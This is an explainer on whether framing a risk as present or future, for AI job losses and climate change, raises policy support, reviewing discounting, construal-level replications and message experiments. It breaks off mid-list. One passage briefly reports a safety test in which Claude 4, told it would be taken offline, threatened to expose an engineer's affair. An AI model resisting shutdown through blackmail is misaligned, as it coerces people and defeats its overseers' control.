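# How framing a risk as future or already present shapes policy uptake

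## What it means to call a risk future or present

People who warn of a danger can describe it as lying ahead or as already happening. Scientists, campaigners, companies and officials face this choice whenever they write about climate change, smoking, drug-resistant infections or artificial intelligence (AI), and many choose in the belief that one version will do more to bring about new rules. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of that belief, mostly on climate and health, while work on AI is newer.

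The loss of entry-level office jobs to AI has been described as both a future risk and a present one. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast in an interview that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He hoped to jar the government and other AI companies into preparing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). In August 2026 three Stanford researchers, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, described a change already under way in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), which used payroll records covering millions of American workers. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier.

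A voter or legislator might respond differently to a forecast of job losses than to payroll figures showing that jobs have already been lost. To find out which prompts more action, we have to define what counts as action, then separate the effect of the harm's timing from the effects of everything else that differs between the two statements.

### Frames, distance and focusing events

To frame an issue is to select some parts of it and make them more prominent in a text. This is the standard definition, from communication scholar Entman's *Framing* (1993). In Entman's account, writers use frames to define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgment and recommend a treatment. Framing doesn't require saying anything false, so Amodei's forecast and the payroll figures could both be right.

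A temporal frame is the part of a message that places a harm in the past, present or future. Psychological distance is how remote something feels to the reader in time, in space, in likelihood or in the people it affects. A forecast for 2030 may feel close to a student who graduates next spring, while a retired lawyer may see this month's payroll figures as somebody else's trouble. Theories of construal level (how abstractly or concretely a person thinks about something) and of discounting (giving a gain or loss less weight the later it comes) give reasons to expect nearness to matter.

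Sometimes an event frames a risk. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts an issue on the political agenda. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as four types of focusing event, and found that their effects differed. Outrage at the damage from the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that ran aground off Alaska in 1989, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill cleanups. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, which Birkland connects with its intangible effects and an already polarized debate. A focusing event can also make a risk seem both present and future. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that these events can reveal potential harms as well as current ones, so that people who see one oil spill start to think about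 the next.

### From attention to an enacted rule

Policy uptake is a series of stages: attention, concern, policy support, public action, a place on the legislative agenda and an enacted rule. In the case of the jobs warning, people first have to notice it and then worry about it. They may then favor a remedy, such as money for retraining or the "token tax" on AI companies' revenue that Amodei floated. Some of them may sign a petition or write to a representative. A committee may then take the matter up, and a legislature may pass a law.

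A change at one end of this chain often does not reach the other. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) report survey experiments on members of the public and on political elites. They found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose opinions normally go together.

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share climate information online, and effort on a tedious number-screening task. Participants could complete up to eight pages of the task, and each completed page paid for a real tree.

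A different intervention came out on top for each attitude:

- Belief rose most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, when the intervention reduced psychological distance.
- Policy support rose most, by 2.6 points, when participants wrote a letter for a child close to them to read in the future.
- Willingness to share rose most, by 12.1 points, after gloomy material meant to stir negative emotion.

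No intervention led people to plant more trees than the control group did, and several appeared to reduce planting, including the one that decreased psychological distance. This may be partly because the interventions that lowered planting also took the longest, and people will spend only so much time on a survey. But some of the negative effects remained after Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent. The distance-reducing intervention was also the most effective at strengthening belief, so a campaigner who measured only belief would have missed its apparent effect on planting. The intervention that did best on policy support directed people's attention to the future.

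People can also worry about a risk and want government action without much political conflict over it. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded both their opinions and their signatures on online petitions. They found widespread pessimism about how AI will affect the labor market and substantial demand for government action. Yet they wrote in March 2026 that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies.

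The last links depend more on institutions than on readers. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) discusses the "policy monopoly", an idea the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones introduced in 1993. A policy monopoly is a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who gets access to the institutions that decide it. While it lasts, policy can stay unchanged for years, whatever the public thinks.

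### What changes along with the date

Put the two statements about entry-level jobs side by side, and the date turns out to be one difference among several.

The future and present versions of the risk differ in severity, in who is hurt and in how concrete they are. The future version is much larger. Amodei warned that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an employment gap in one age group and no evidence of widespread displacement across the economy. The forecast covers technology, finance, law and consulting, and an unemployment rate of 20 percent would affect nearly everybody. The payroll gap affects people in their early twenties, with no comparable gap among experienced workers. The present version is also more concrete, because payroll records count actual employees while the forecast gives a range of rates and a range of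 years.

Future and present risks are hardest to separate by certainty, because both can be in doubt. A forecast may not come true, and forecasters revise. A year after the interview, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was changing his narrative. With a present harm, the doubt can be about what is causing it. In their summary of the payroll study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their patterns descriptive and decline to say how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used.

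If readers of the payroll figures supported regulation more than readers of the forecast did, the result would not show that describing the risk as present rather than future caused the difference. The figures might have seemed more certain or more concrete, readers might have children the same age as the workers described, or they might trust professors more than someone who sells AI.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came close to varying only the date of a risk in a study of 2,440 American adults, whose abstract appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, with the arrival year given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no timeline, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Shorter timelines generally raised neither concern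 nor support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Reading any of the three forecasts did raise concern about unemployment, but it did not change policy preferences.

Menon and Zhang fielded the survey in March 2024, when all three dates lay in the future, so the experiment compares a near future with a far one and leaves out the present. Changing only the date may also change how credible the message is. The 2060 version produced more worry about job loss than the earlier dates did, which ScienceBlog discusses as a problem of credibility. A reader who finds 2026 absurd stops believing the message instead of feeling that the risk is nearer.

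### Gradual and catastrophic harm

Gradual AI harm is damage that builds up in small steps with no single event, such as the loss of entry-level jobs or growing dependence on AI. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility of sudden harm on a vast scale, up to human extinction. Calling gradual harm "present" and catastrophe "future" does not mean that gradual harm is easier to see. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest, a difference that the total does not show. Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace this payroll gap mainly to firms hiring fewer young people, and much less to workers leaving or losing their jobs. Reduced hiring leaves no dismissed workers for reporters to interview. Some writers extend this kind of slow change to society as a whole and call it gradual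 disempowerment, a piecemeal loss of human influence.

A catastrophe that has not happened can be easy to picture. The Axios article with Amodei's forecast also described a test of Claude 4, then Anthropic's newest model. Testers gave the model access to emails suggesting that it would soon be taken offline, and it threatened to reveal the responsible engineer's extramarital affair. The test brings to mind an AI system escaping human control, which has not happened and may never happen. It is still easier to picture than a hiring slowdown, because blackmail makes a story with a villain and a victim.

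A gradual risk can still be severe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. Even assuming pragmatic countermeasures, they gave five of them a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Those five included inequality and unemployment, along with weapons and cyberattacks. This is partly because an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and slow damage can pass the dollar threshold without any sudden event.

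### How researchers test a message

Five kinds of study supply most of the evidence, and they reach different parts of the chain.

| Design | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Ask a sample of people what they believe, fear or favor | How common a view is and who holds it | Whether any message produced the view |
| Forced-choice test | Ask people to pick the more persuasive of several messages | Which message people like, or expect to work | Whether either message changed anyone |
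| Exposure experiment | Show randomly chosen people different messages and compare their later attitudes or acts | The average effect of a message soon after people read it | Whether the effect lasts, or survives rival messages |
| Field experiment | Randomly vary real mailings, adverts or visits and record what people do | Effects amid the distractions of ordinary life | Whether anything reaches the statute book |
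| Policy history | Trace how a law came about, or failed to | How issues reach the agenda and become rules | Which of many simultaneous causes mattered |

Surveys are the most plentiful kind of evidence. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), for instance, asked 1,026 Swedes about the likelihood and timing of six AI developments, and found that 40.9 percent expected mass unemployment and 82.6 percent expected medical breakthroughs. Campaigners can learn from such figures what an audience already thinks, but not how a leaflet would change those views.

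Exposure experiments randomly assign people to read different messages, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the messages. The better experiments record actions as well as opinions. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 climate messages on 31,324 US residents. One outcome was whether participants wrote a real letter to a representative, which the researchers then delivered. The most consistently effective message raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. It stressed what people can achieve together and how good taking part feels, and had little to do with when the harm arrives.

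Gains of that size are unusual. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) pooled decades of research on choices of this sort, covering 1,149 studies with 280,591 subjects according to Utrecht University's *Is there a golden formula for designing the most persuasive message?*. The typical difference between two versions of a message was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Results varied so much that the version with the better average could easily do worse in the next study. These findings give little reason to expect a large gain from a change of tense.

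Forced-choice tests need the most care, because their results are easily mistaken for effects. People who pick the forecast as "more persuasive" are giving an opinion about persuasion, and the test doesn't measure whether the forecast persuaded them. People are poor judges of this even in their own case. During Alabama's 2017 Senate race, a polling firm asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him, and 29 percent answered "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters meant that they supported him anyway. People asked how much their opinion has changed often report the opinion itself. Graham and Coppock checked such answers against randomized experiments and found that they exaggerate change. Such answers also get the direction of an effect wrong far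 more often than an alternative in which people state their view and then guess what it would have been without the news. The paper's later *Errata* leave this last result intact.

Persuasiveness ratings can fail to show which of two messages is more effective, even if people who rate a message highly also tend to be the people it moves, as one defense of the ratings holds. Imagine an enthusiast who rates the forecast 9 and the payroll figures 8. The forecast moves this reader by 3 points and the payroll figures by 4. A skeptic rates them 4 and 3, and moves by 0 points and 1 point. Ratings and movement are strongly correlated across these numbers (about 0.87), but both readers rate the forecast higher and are moved further by the payroll figures.

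In a forecasting exercise linked to the 63-country climate experiment, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did. But Vlasceanu and colleagues report that no group predicted the effects on behavior accurately compared with simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would work.

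## Theories of why timing should matter, and their tests

Campaigners who describe a harm as already present can appeal to two ideas about how people make decisions. The first is discounting, which means giving a delayed harm less weight than an immediate one. The second is construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. Researchers have found discounting almost everywhere they have looked for it. The evidence for construal level theory is much weaker. In April 2026, a very large replication found that the theory's best-known effect was less than a tenth of the size previously reported.

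### How much a delayed loss weighs

Economists usually assume that a loss shrinks in weight by the same proportion for every year of delay. For a loss of size A, an annual discount rate r and a delay of D years, the weight today is

V = A / (1 + r)^D

How much a loss 25 years away counts today depends heavily on the discount rate. A loss of 100 units counts as 100/1.03^25, or about 48, at 3 percent a year, and as about 18 at 7 percent.

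People's actual choices tend to follow a different curve. Trope and Liberman, in *Temporal Construal* (2003), review experiments in which value falls steeply at first and then more gently as the delay grows. The simplest formula with this shape is the hyperbolic rule,

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k sets how steep the fall is. With k = 0.25, the same loss weighs 100/7.25, or about 14.

| Delay | 3% a year | 7% a year | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 |
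|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 year | 97 | 93 | 80 |
| 5 years | 86 | 71 | 44 |
| 10 years | 74 | 51 | 29 |
| 25 years | 48 | 18 | 14 |
| 50 years | 23 | 3 | 7 |

On the hyperbolic curve, a harm loses 20 points of weight in the first year of delay, but only about half a point when the delay grows from 24 years to 25. Persuading readers that next year's harm has already begun should therefore increase its weight far more than persuading them that a harm will arrive in 24 years instead of 25.

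Doubt shrinks the loss further. The textbook treatment is to multiply by p, the probability that the loss happens at all:

V = p × A / (1 + r)^D

If the chance is 10 percent, the weights of 48, 18 and 14 become 4.8, 1.8 and 1.4, and a certain loss of 100 today far outweighs them. But discounting doesn't always favor the present harm, because a future loss can be large enough to make up for delay and doubt. At a 3 percent discount rate, a one-in-ten chance of losing about 2,100 in 25 years weighs as much as a certain loss of 100 today. Under the hyperbolic rule, the later loss has to be 7,250. Someone warning of a global catastrophe may well be claiming an even larger difference in size.

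The formulas also suggest a possible reason why earlier dates for AI job losses did not raise concern in Menon and Zhang's experiment. With k = 0.25, a loss forecast for 2026, 2030 or 2060 would have weighed about 67, 40 or 10 at the time of their survey, so discounting alone predicts a large difference. But if a reader gives the 2026 forecast a 10 percent chance of coming true and the 2060 forecast a 70 percent chance, the weights become 6.7 and 7. These probabilities are invented, but they show how an earlier forecast's lower credibility could offset the effect of its closer date.

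### Plans that look good until the bill arrives

Hyperbolic discounting also implies that people can change their minds when only the date has changed. Suppose a government can pay 50 in twenty years' time to prevent a loss of 100 five years after that. Today, with k = 0.25, the payment weighs 50/6, or about 8, and the loss weighs 100/7.25, or about 14, so prevention looks worthwhile. Twenty years later, the payment is due and weighs the full 50, while the loss, still five years off, weighs 100/2.25, or about 44, so the government refuses to pay for the plan it once backed.

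This reversal cannot happen at a constant annual discount rate. Bringing both dates closer by the same number of years multiplies both weights by the same factor, so whichever was heavier stays heavier. Under the hyperbolic rule, the nearer item gains weight faster. In this example the two weights are equal, at 40 each, when the cost is one year away, and after that the cost outweighs the harm. (Politicians facing an election may have further reasons to postpone the cost.) A distant start date may therefore make a rule easier to agree on, but the agreement may not last until the cost is due.

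In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns like these among 13,629 people in 61 countries. Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in twelve months. If they took the immediate money, the delayed offer rose to $600 and then to $750. People elsewhere saw local sums, scaled to about a tenth of average monthly household income. The researchers found both discounting and reversals in every country. In a reversal, for example, a person prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but would rather have $550 in two years than $500 in one. Discounting was stronger where inflation and economic inequality were higher.

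Warnings, though, are about losses, often large ones. People discount losses less than gains, so someone who takes $500 now instead of waiting for $550 may also prefer paying $500 now to paying $550 later. Trope and Liberman add that people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and that dreading a loss can make it matter more. A discount curve fitted to modest cash gains therefore probably understates how much people care about a serious future harm. Campaigners also apply these findings beyond what the studies tested. Participants made hypothetical choices about their own money, and they may not discount other people's jobs or lives at the same rate.

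### From distance to abstraction

Discounting formulas leave out what people have in mind when they think about a harm. Construal level theory is an attempt to fill that gap. Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began with distance in time in 1998, and *Temporal Construal* already suggested that other kinds of distance work in the same way. They set out the general version in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). The argument goes roughly like this:

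1. People directly experience only themselves, here and now. They have to construct everything else in their minds, including the future, other places, other people's points of view and things that might never happen.
2. The farther something is from the self here and now, the more abstractly people construct it. They keep the gist and drop the details.
3. People judge an event by the features that their mental picture of it contains.
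4. With distance, then, the core features of an event count for more in people's judgments and the details count for less.

A core feature of an event is one that changes the event's meaning if it changes. A computer's processing power is a core feature, for example, but the color of its frame is not. The core of an action is usually its purpose. Trope and Liberman give the example of handing a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway late at night. Described abstractly, this is helping somebody, which appeals to most people. Described concretely, it means taking out a wallet in front of a stranger on an empty platform. They predict that the act will seem more attractive when it is far in the future, because people will then think of it as helping. By the same reasoning, cheating on an exam should seem worse when it is far in the future, because people will then think of it as "cheating",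 which sounds worse than peeking at a neighbor's exam to compare answers.

According to Trope and Liberman, people place more value on abstract features and less on details as distance grows. This differs from simple discounting, in which everything loses weight with distance.

Trope and Liberman suggest that people think abstractly about distant events out of habit. We usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, so it makes sense to start with general goals and leave the specifics for later. People come to associate distance with abstraction, and keep thinking abstractly about distant events even when they have the same information about them as about near ones.

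Campaigners usually conclude from these theories that they should present a harm as close, so that readers picture it concretely and feel its urgency. For example, a mother who hears that firms have already stopped hiring juniors may think of her daughter's unanswered job applications. This advice is common in climate communication, although *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* finds little evidence that reducing psychological distance works on its own.

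But the theory supports the opposite advice equally well, because practical details can put people off. In early experiments on the theory, people gave more weight to how desirable an outcome was when deciding about the distant future, and to how feasible it was when deciding about the near future. People would therefore associate an imminent law to protect entry-level jobs with forms, inspectors and perhaps a more expensive chatbot subscription, but would see the same law ten years away as a matter of fairness to the young. If an audience's principles favor action and the practicalities count against it, distance in time should raise support.

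So the predicted direction depends on whether people prefer the abstract picture to the concrete one. A researcher has to establish that before running the experiment, because otherwise the theory can explain any result.

### The 2026 replication

Both pieces of advice depend on the argument's second step, that people think about distant events more abstractly. Liberman and Trope tested this in 1998 on 32 people. Participants read a list of 19 everyday activities and chose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the options were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Some participants imagined doing the activities tomorrow and others next year. The next-year group chose more of the abstract descriptions (d = 0.92).

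The statistic d, also known as the standardized mean difference, is

d = (mean of the distant group − mean of the near group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary around their average, so dividing by it shows how large the gap between the groups is relative to that variation. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.92 means that a random member of the distant group outscores a random member of the near group about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

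Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,941 people in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026). It was one of four experiments in a project that spanned 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. People who imagined acting next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions on average, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined acting tomorrow. With a standard deviation of about 4, that difference of 0.32 gives d = 0.08, which means a random member of the distant group would outscore a random member of the near group about 52 percent of the time.

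The other three experiments used the same questionnaire, or parts of it, with a different kind of distance.

| Distance | Near version | Far version | Original d | 2026 d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting tomorrow | Acting next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A new home just outside one's own city | A new home outside a far-off city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
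| Other people | A person much like oneself | A person of another age, gender and background | No direct original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving | Helping a friend who has a 5% chance of moving | No direct original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

For the last two kinds of distance, Calderon and colleagues found no suitable study to copy and adapted the earlier designs. The effect of distance from other people is the largest in the table, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts, because participants described the actions of people like themselves more abstractly. This seems to have happened because the abstract descriptions on the questionnaire mostly sound nicer than the concrete ones, and participants chose nicer descriptions for people who resembled them. After Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect fell to almost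 zero (d = 0.006). The same adjustment raised the effect of time to 0.12, which fits the theory better but is still far below 0.92.

The null result for likelihood follows an earlier failed replication, Calderon (2020), which advised researchers to stop treating likelihood as a form of psychological distance until further tests establish the link. This matters for risk warnings because future harms are usually also uncertain.

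The original figure was so far off mostly because the studies were small. Half of the earlier experiments on distance and abstraction had 70 participants or fewer. Calderon and colleagues calculate that a study needs 4,927 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. Small samples give erratic estimates, and if journals mostly publish the striking ones, the literature will overstate the effect. In *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood list earlier studies that used the same questionnaire. Three studies with between 26 and 34 participants found effects from 0.68 to 0.88, while an unpublished one with 897 participants found a small effect in the opposite direction.

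*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) makes it less likely that Calderon and colleagues simply picked the wrong experiments. For the audit, researchers drew 20 published studies at random from the literature on the theory and reran them with samples two and a half times the size of the originals, 6,513 people in all. Nineteen of the 20 studies failed to replicate.

### The theorists' reply

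Defenders of the theory blame the way the laboratories ran the project. Their commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, argues that some participants were inattentive, some answered in a language that was not their own, and some translations lost the original intent. It also argues that the ways of conveying distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with how pleasant the descriptions sounded. It reports a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of time on abstraction.

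The complaint about attention has some merit. The time experiment varied only when participants were supposed to imagine the activities taking place, and 21.5 percent of them could not correctly pick that time from six options. Yet when Calderon and colleagues excluded these participants, the estimate stayed at 0.08, and the interval around it widened just enough to include zero. A defender can answer that someone may remember the words "next year" without having imagined next year.

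Translation looks like a weaker explanation. Independent translators checked each version by translating it back into the original language, and the effect did not detectably vary by country or language.

As for whether the manipulations were too weak, participants rated "next year" as much more distant than "tomorrow" (d = 0.98). But these ratings came from people in the project's other three experiments, because Calderon and colleagues wanted ratings that earlier answers had not influenced. The commentary criticizes the checks for not testing the actual manipulations, and both sides have a reasonable argument.

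Sánchez and colleagues provide better evidence for the theory than any of these complaints. They brought students to a laboratory, had them select the exact date one day or one year ahead, and gave them a minute to imagine their lives at that point. They excluded anyone who entered the wrong date or later misremembered the time frame. Among the remaining 485 students, those who imagined a year ahead chose 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, and those who imagined the next day chose 12.60 (d = 0.276). They had registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes selective reporting an unlikely explanation.

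I think time probably does have a small effect on abstraction, at least when people pay close attention. But 0.276 is less than a third of the original figure, and it took a minute of guided imagination to produce, which people skimming a news story about AI will not do. Defenders can fairly add that the questionnaire covers only one aspect of abstraction, whether people think about why they do something or how. Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions of design and measurement, and asks psychologists to stop treating such results as a verdict of success or failure. That is reasonable advice for people developing the theory, but campaigners need an effect large enough to use, and nobody has shown one.

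### Timing without abstraction

None of this counts against discounting, which doesn't depend on construal level theory. Someone can picture a flood in 2050 vividly and still give it little weight. Participants in the 61-country study chose between sums of money at different dates, and the pattern in their choices holds whether or not distance makes people think abstractly.

Calderon and colleagues tested only whether distance changes how abstractly people think, not whether it changes what they value or do. The timing of a risk could still affect concern or policy support through discounting, doubt or dread. They do ask how such a tiny effect on abstraction could explain the much larger effects on behavior that earlier studies reported. The theory is no longer good grounds for claiming that present-tense warnings work, so that claim needs to be tested by measuring policy support or action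 directly.

In the project's pretests, the lead researchers asked people outright to imagine events in concrete or abstract terms. Answers to the same questionnaire shifted by d = 1.42, nearly eighteen times the effect of moving an action from tomorrow to next year. A writer who wants readers to think concretely can therefore describe a harm concretely whatever its date, for example by naming a trade, a town and a wage in a warning about 2035. A report on the last quarter can still be abstract if it gives only percentages.

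## Climate change: surveys and message experiments

Climate communication guides have long advised campaigners to make climate change feel closer by showing heat and floods near people's homes instead of a polar bear on shrinking ice. The Australian Psychological Society, for instance, recommends pointing out the rising number of extreme heat days in a person's town. Cognitive psychologist Ben Newell asks in UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) whether this is good advice for anyone who wants more climate action.

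*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) argues that climate change probably seems less distant to people than is often assumed. The paper reviews opinion polls, correlational studies, experiments and climate communication guides, which were written for readers including government workers, health experts and astronauts. According to the environmental magazine Grist, only 6 percent of the guides that recommended talking about local impacts mentioned that the strategy lacked solid evidence.

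Anyone who follows the advice to make climate change feel closer assumes that the public sees it as remote and would do more if it felt nearer. Van Valkengoed and colleagues found little support for either assumption.

### What people already believe

Many people thought climate change was already happening long before campaigners worried that it seemed distant. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 48 percent of Americans said that global warming had already begun. In a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, nearly 70 percent saw climate change as a risk to their own country over the next 20 years. Van Valkengoed and colleagues examined 27 polls from around the world and concluded that most people see climate change as happening now and close by.

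How close people consider climate change to be depends on how the question is worded. Reynolds (2024), in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*, reports a poll in which 82 percent of Europeans, 76 percent of Americans and 98 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that climate change was affecting their everyday lives, and a British poll in which only 21 percent thought it had already affected them significantly. These results are compatible, since a hot week is enough to count as an impact, but most people would want more than that before calling it significant.

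People also seem to separate when climate harm occurs from where it occurs. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022) reviewed 84 studies in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* and found that participants often felt farther from climate change in space than in time. In one study, 524 American engineering students thought that nature was already suffering but that they would be among the last to feel the effects. British schoolchildren who wrote questions for climate experts placed today's impacts geographically farther away than future ones. Audiences like these may take the news that climate change has already begun to mean harm somewhere else, such as a drought on another continent.

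This is hard to reconcile with the assumption in construal level theory that the different kinds of distance rise and fall together. It also makes campaigning harder, because a message can make a harm seem closer in time but farther away in space.

The belief that the public sees climate change as distant comes partly from careless citation. A much-cited 2011 paper, "The Psychological Distance of Climate Change", reported a survey in which more than half of the British respondents expected to see the effects where they lived. Van Valkengoed told Grist that writers often cite it as finding the opposite. She and Newell both suggest, plausibly, that repeating the mistake could do harm, because people who believe that everyone else considers climate change a problem for later may decide to wait too.

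### What a distance score measures

Many surveys find that people who feel close to climate change are more willing to act than people who don't, but others find no direct link, and some find the reverse. Reynolds describes respondents who expected severe consequences for society but mild ones for themselves. They strongly supported climate policy, especially if they thought developing countries would suffer.

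These correlations are hard to interpret, partly because researchers have not agreed on what they are measuring. Many questionnaires treat doubt about whether climate change is real as one kind of distance, so a skeptic gets a high distance score and also opposes climate policy. If researchers average that doubt with answers about time and place, the correlation with policy support may have little to do with when people expect the harm.

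Keller and colleagues found other problems of this sort. Some questionnaires ask whether people feel the impacts mostly nearby or mostly far away. Someone who expects severe impacts both at home and abroad has no good answer, and may end up with the same score as someone who expects none at home. Experimenters have used "the distant future" to mean ten years from now, thirty years from now or the end of the century, so two studies that report the same result for temporal distance may not have tested the same thing.

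Fesenfeld and Rinscheid (2021) used a better measure in *Emphasizing Urgency of Climate Change Is Insufficient to Increase Policy Support*. They asked voters in Germany and the United States whether climate change was already a serious problem and, separately, whether it would be one for future generations. They classified people who answered yes to both as seeing high urgency, and people who answered yes only to the second as seeing low urgency. This separates skeptics from people who accept the problem but think it will become serious later.

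With that measure, urgency did correlate with support for climate policy, but only for policies that required little change from respondents. Voters who saw climate change as a present problem were more supportive of mitigation in general, but no more supportive of measures against eating meat or driving combustion-engine cars, which would obviously change their own lives.

### Experiments that move the date

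Van Valkengoed and colleagues also looked at 30 experiments in which researchers tried to make climate change feel closer and then measured climate action, such as support for environmental policies, donations or plans to drive less. In more than 80 percent of the experiments, the researchers did not find that this increased climate action.

The count of failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because small experiments usually miss small effects. Thirty of them could mostly fail even if the strategy did a little good. Many also changed the place, the victims and the date together, so they can't isolate the effect of the date. The table below shows some of the experiments in Keller and colleagues' review that concentrated on time. In the first three, participants marked dates on a timeline. Some saw a line that ran to about 2085, which made the marked year look close to the present, and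 others saw a line that ended around 2025, which made the same gap look wide.

| Participants | What varied | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 Canadian students | How near the same date felt | Intentions to act | Higher when the date felt near |
| 182 Canadian students | How near the same date felt | Environmental behavior | Higher when the date felt near |
| 147 Canadian students | How near the same date felt | Intentions to act | No clear difference |
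| 193 South Korean and American students | Impacts now or late in the century | Intentions to act | No clear overall difference |
| 320 Australian students | Videos about the distant past, the time around the present or the distant future | Donations and intentions | No clear difference |
| 376 students in Singapore and the United States | Impacts in 2020, 2047 or 2066 | Policy support | No clear overall difference |

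The two positive results come from samples of 65 and 182 students, which is too little evidence to base a campaign on. But the null results don't rule out a modest effect.

Fesenfeld and Rinscheid's experiment is much more informative because it included 9,911 eligible voters. Participants read a text that presented the impacts of climate change as near or distant in time. Half of these texts also described the role of people's own consumption in cutting emissions, and a control group read neither kind of text. The researchers then measured support for climate mitigation in general, support for the costly policies on meat and cars, and feelings of dread.

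Moving the date increased neither policy support nor dread. If the five groups were about equal in size, a comparison of all the near texts with all the distant ones had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.07, so any effect the experiment missed would likely be too small to be of much use to a campaigner.

An older and much smaller experiment, reported in Bolsen, Reifler and Shapiro's *Discounting or Ideology?*, reached the same result. In it, 801 Americans recruited online in November 2013 read that the climate might be close to a tipping point. Depending on the group, the text gave no timeframe for action or called for action immediately, within one year or within ten years. Half of the participants read about the cost of taxing emissions, and the other half about preventing extreme weather. The timing had no overall effect on willingness to cut one's own emissions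 or on support for an emissions cap or a larger climate budget. With about 100 people in each of eight groups, though, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it was about d = 0.4 or larger.

Bolsen and colleagues also report that people who discount the future heavily were less willing to act, but the paper appears to have the measure backward. Participants chose between $250 now and $410 in a year, and the paper describes those who chose the $410 as the heavy discounters.

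### When the harm arrives and when the bill does

Political ideology mattered far more than timing in Bolsen and colleagues' data, and it also changed the effect of timing. Conservatives were more supportive of a climate budget and of legislation when the deadline for action was further off. Keller and colleagues, however, cite the experiment with students in Singapore and the United States as evidence that conservatives give less support when the impacts are distant.

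These results don't conflict, because the two sets of researchers changed different dates. One changed when the harm would occur, and the other changed the deadline for society to act, and so when the expense would come. A person who discounts the future should find a later harm less worrying and a later expense more acceptable.

Other studies of policy timing fit this reading, though loosely. In one, 420 Americans considered climate policies that would start soon or later. Those who felt close to climate change supported both, while those who felt far from it supported only the later ones. In another, 3,587 Japanese residents chose between policies that differed, among other things, in when the benefits would arrive, and preferred earlier benefits. In a third, with 364 people in Ohio, the start date made no clear difference to support.

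The same distinction affects the most encouraging evidence for present-tense messages. Dasandi, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support*, surveyed about 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. They put together short statements about climate change from four ingredients:

- an opportunity from acting or a threat from not acting
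- the environment, health, the economy or migration
- effects on you personally, your community, your country or the world
- now, 2030 or 2050

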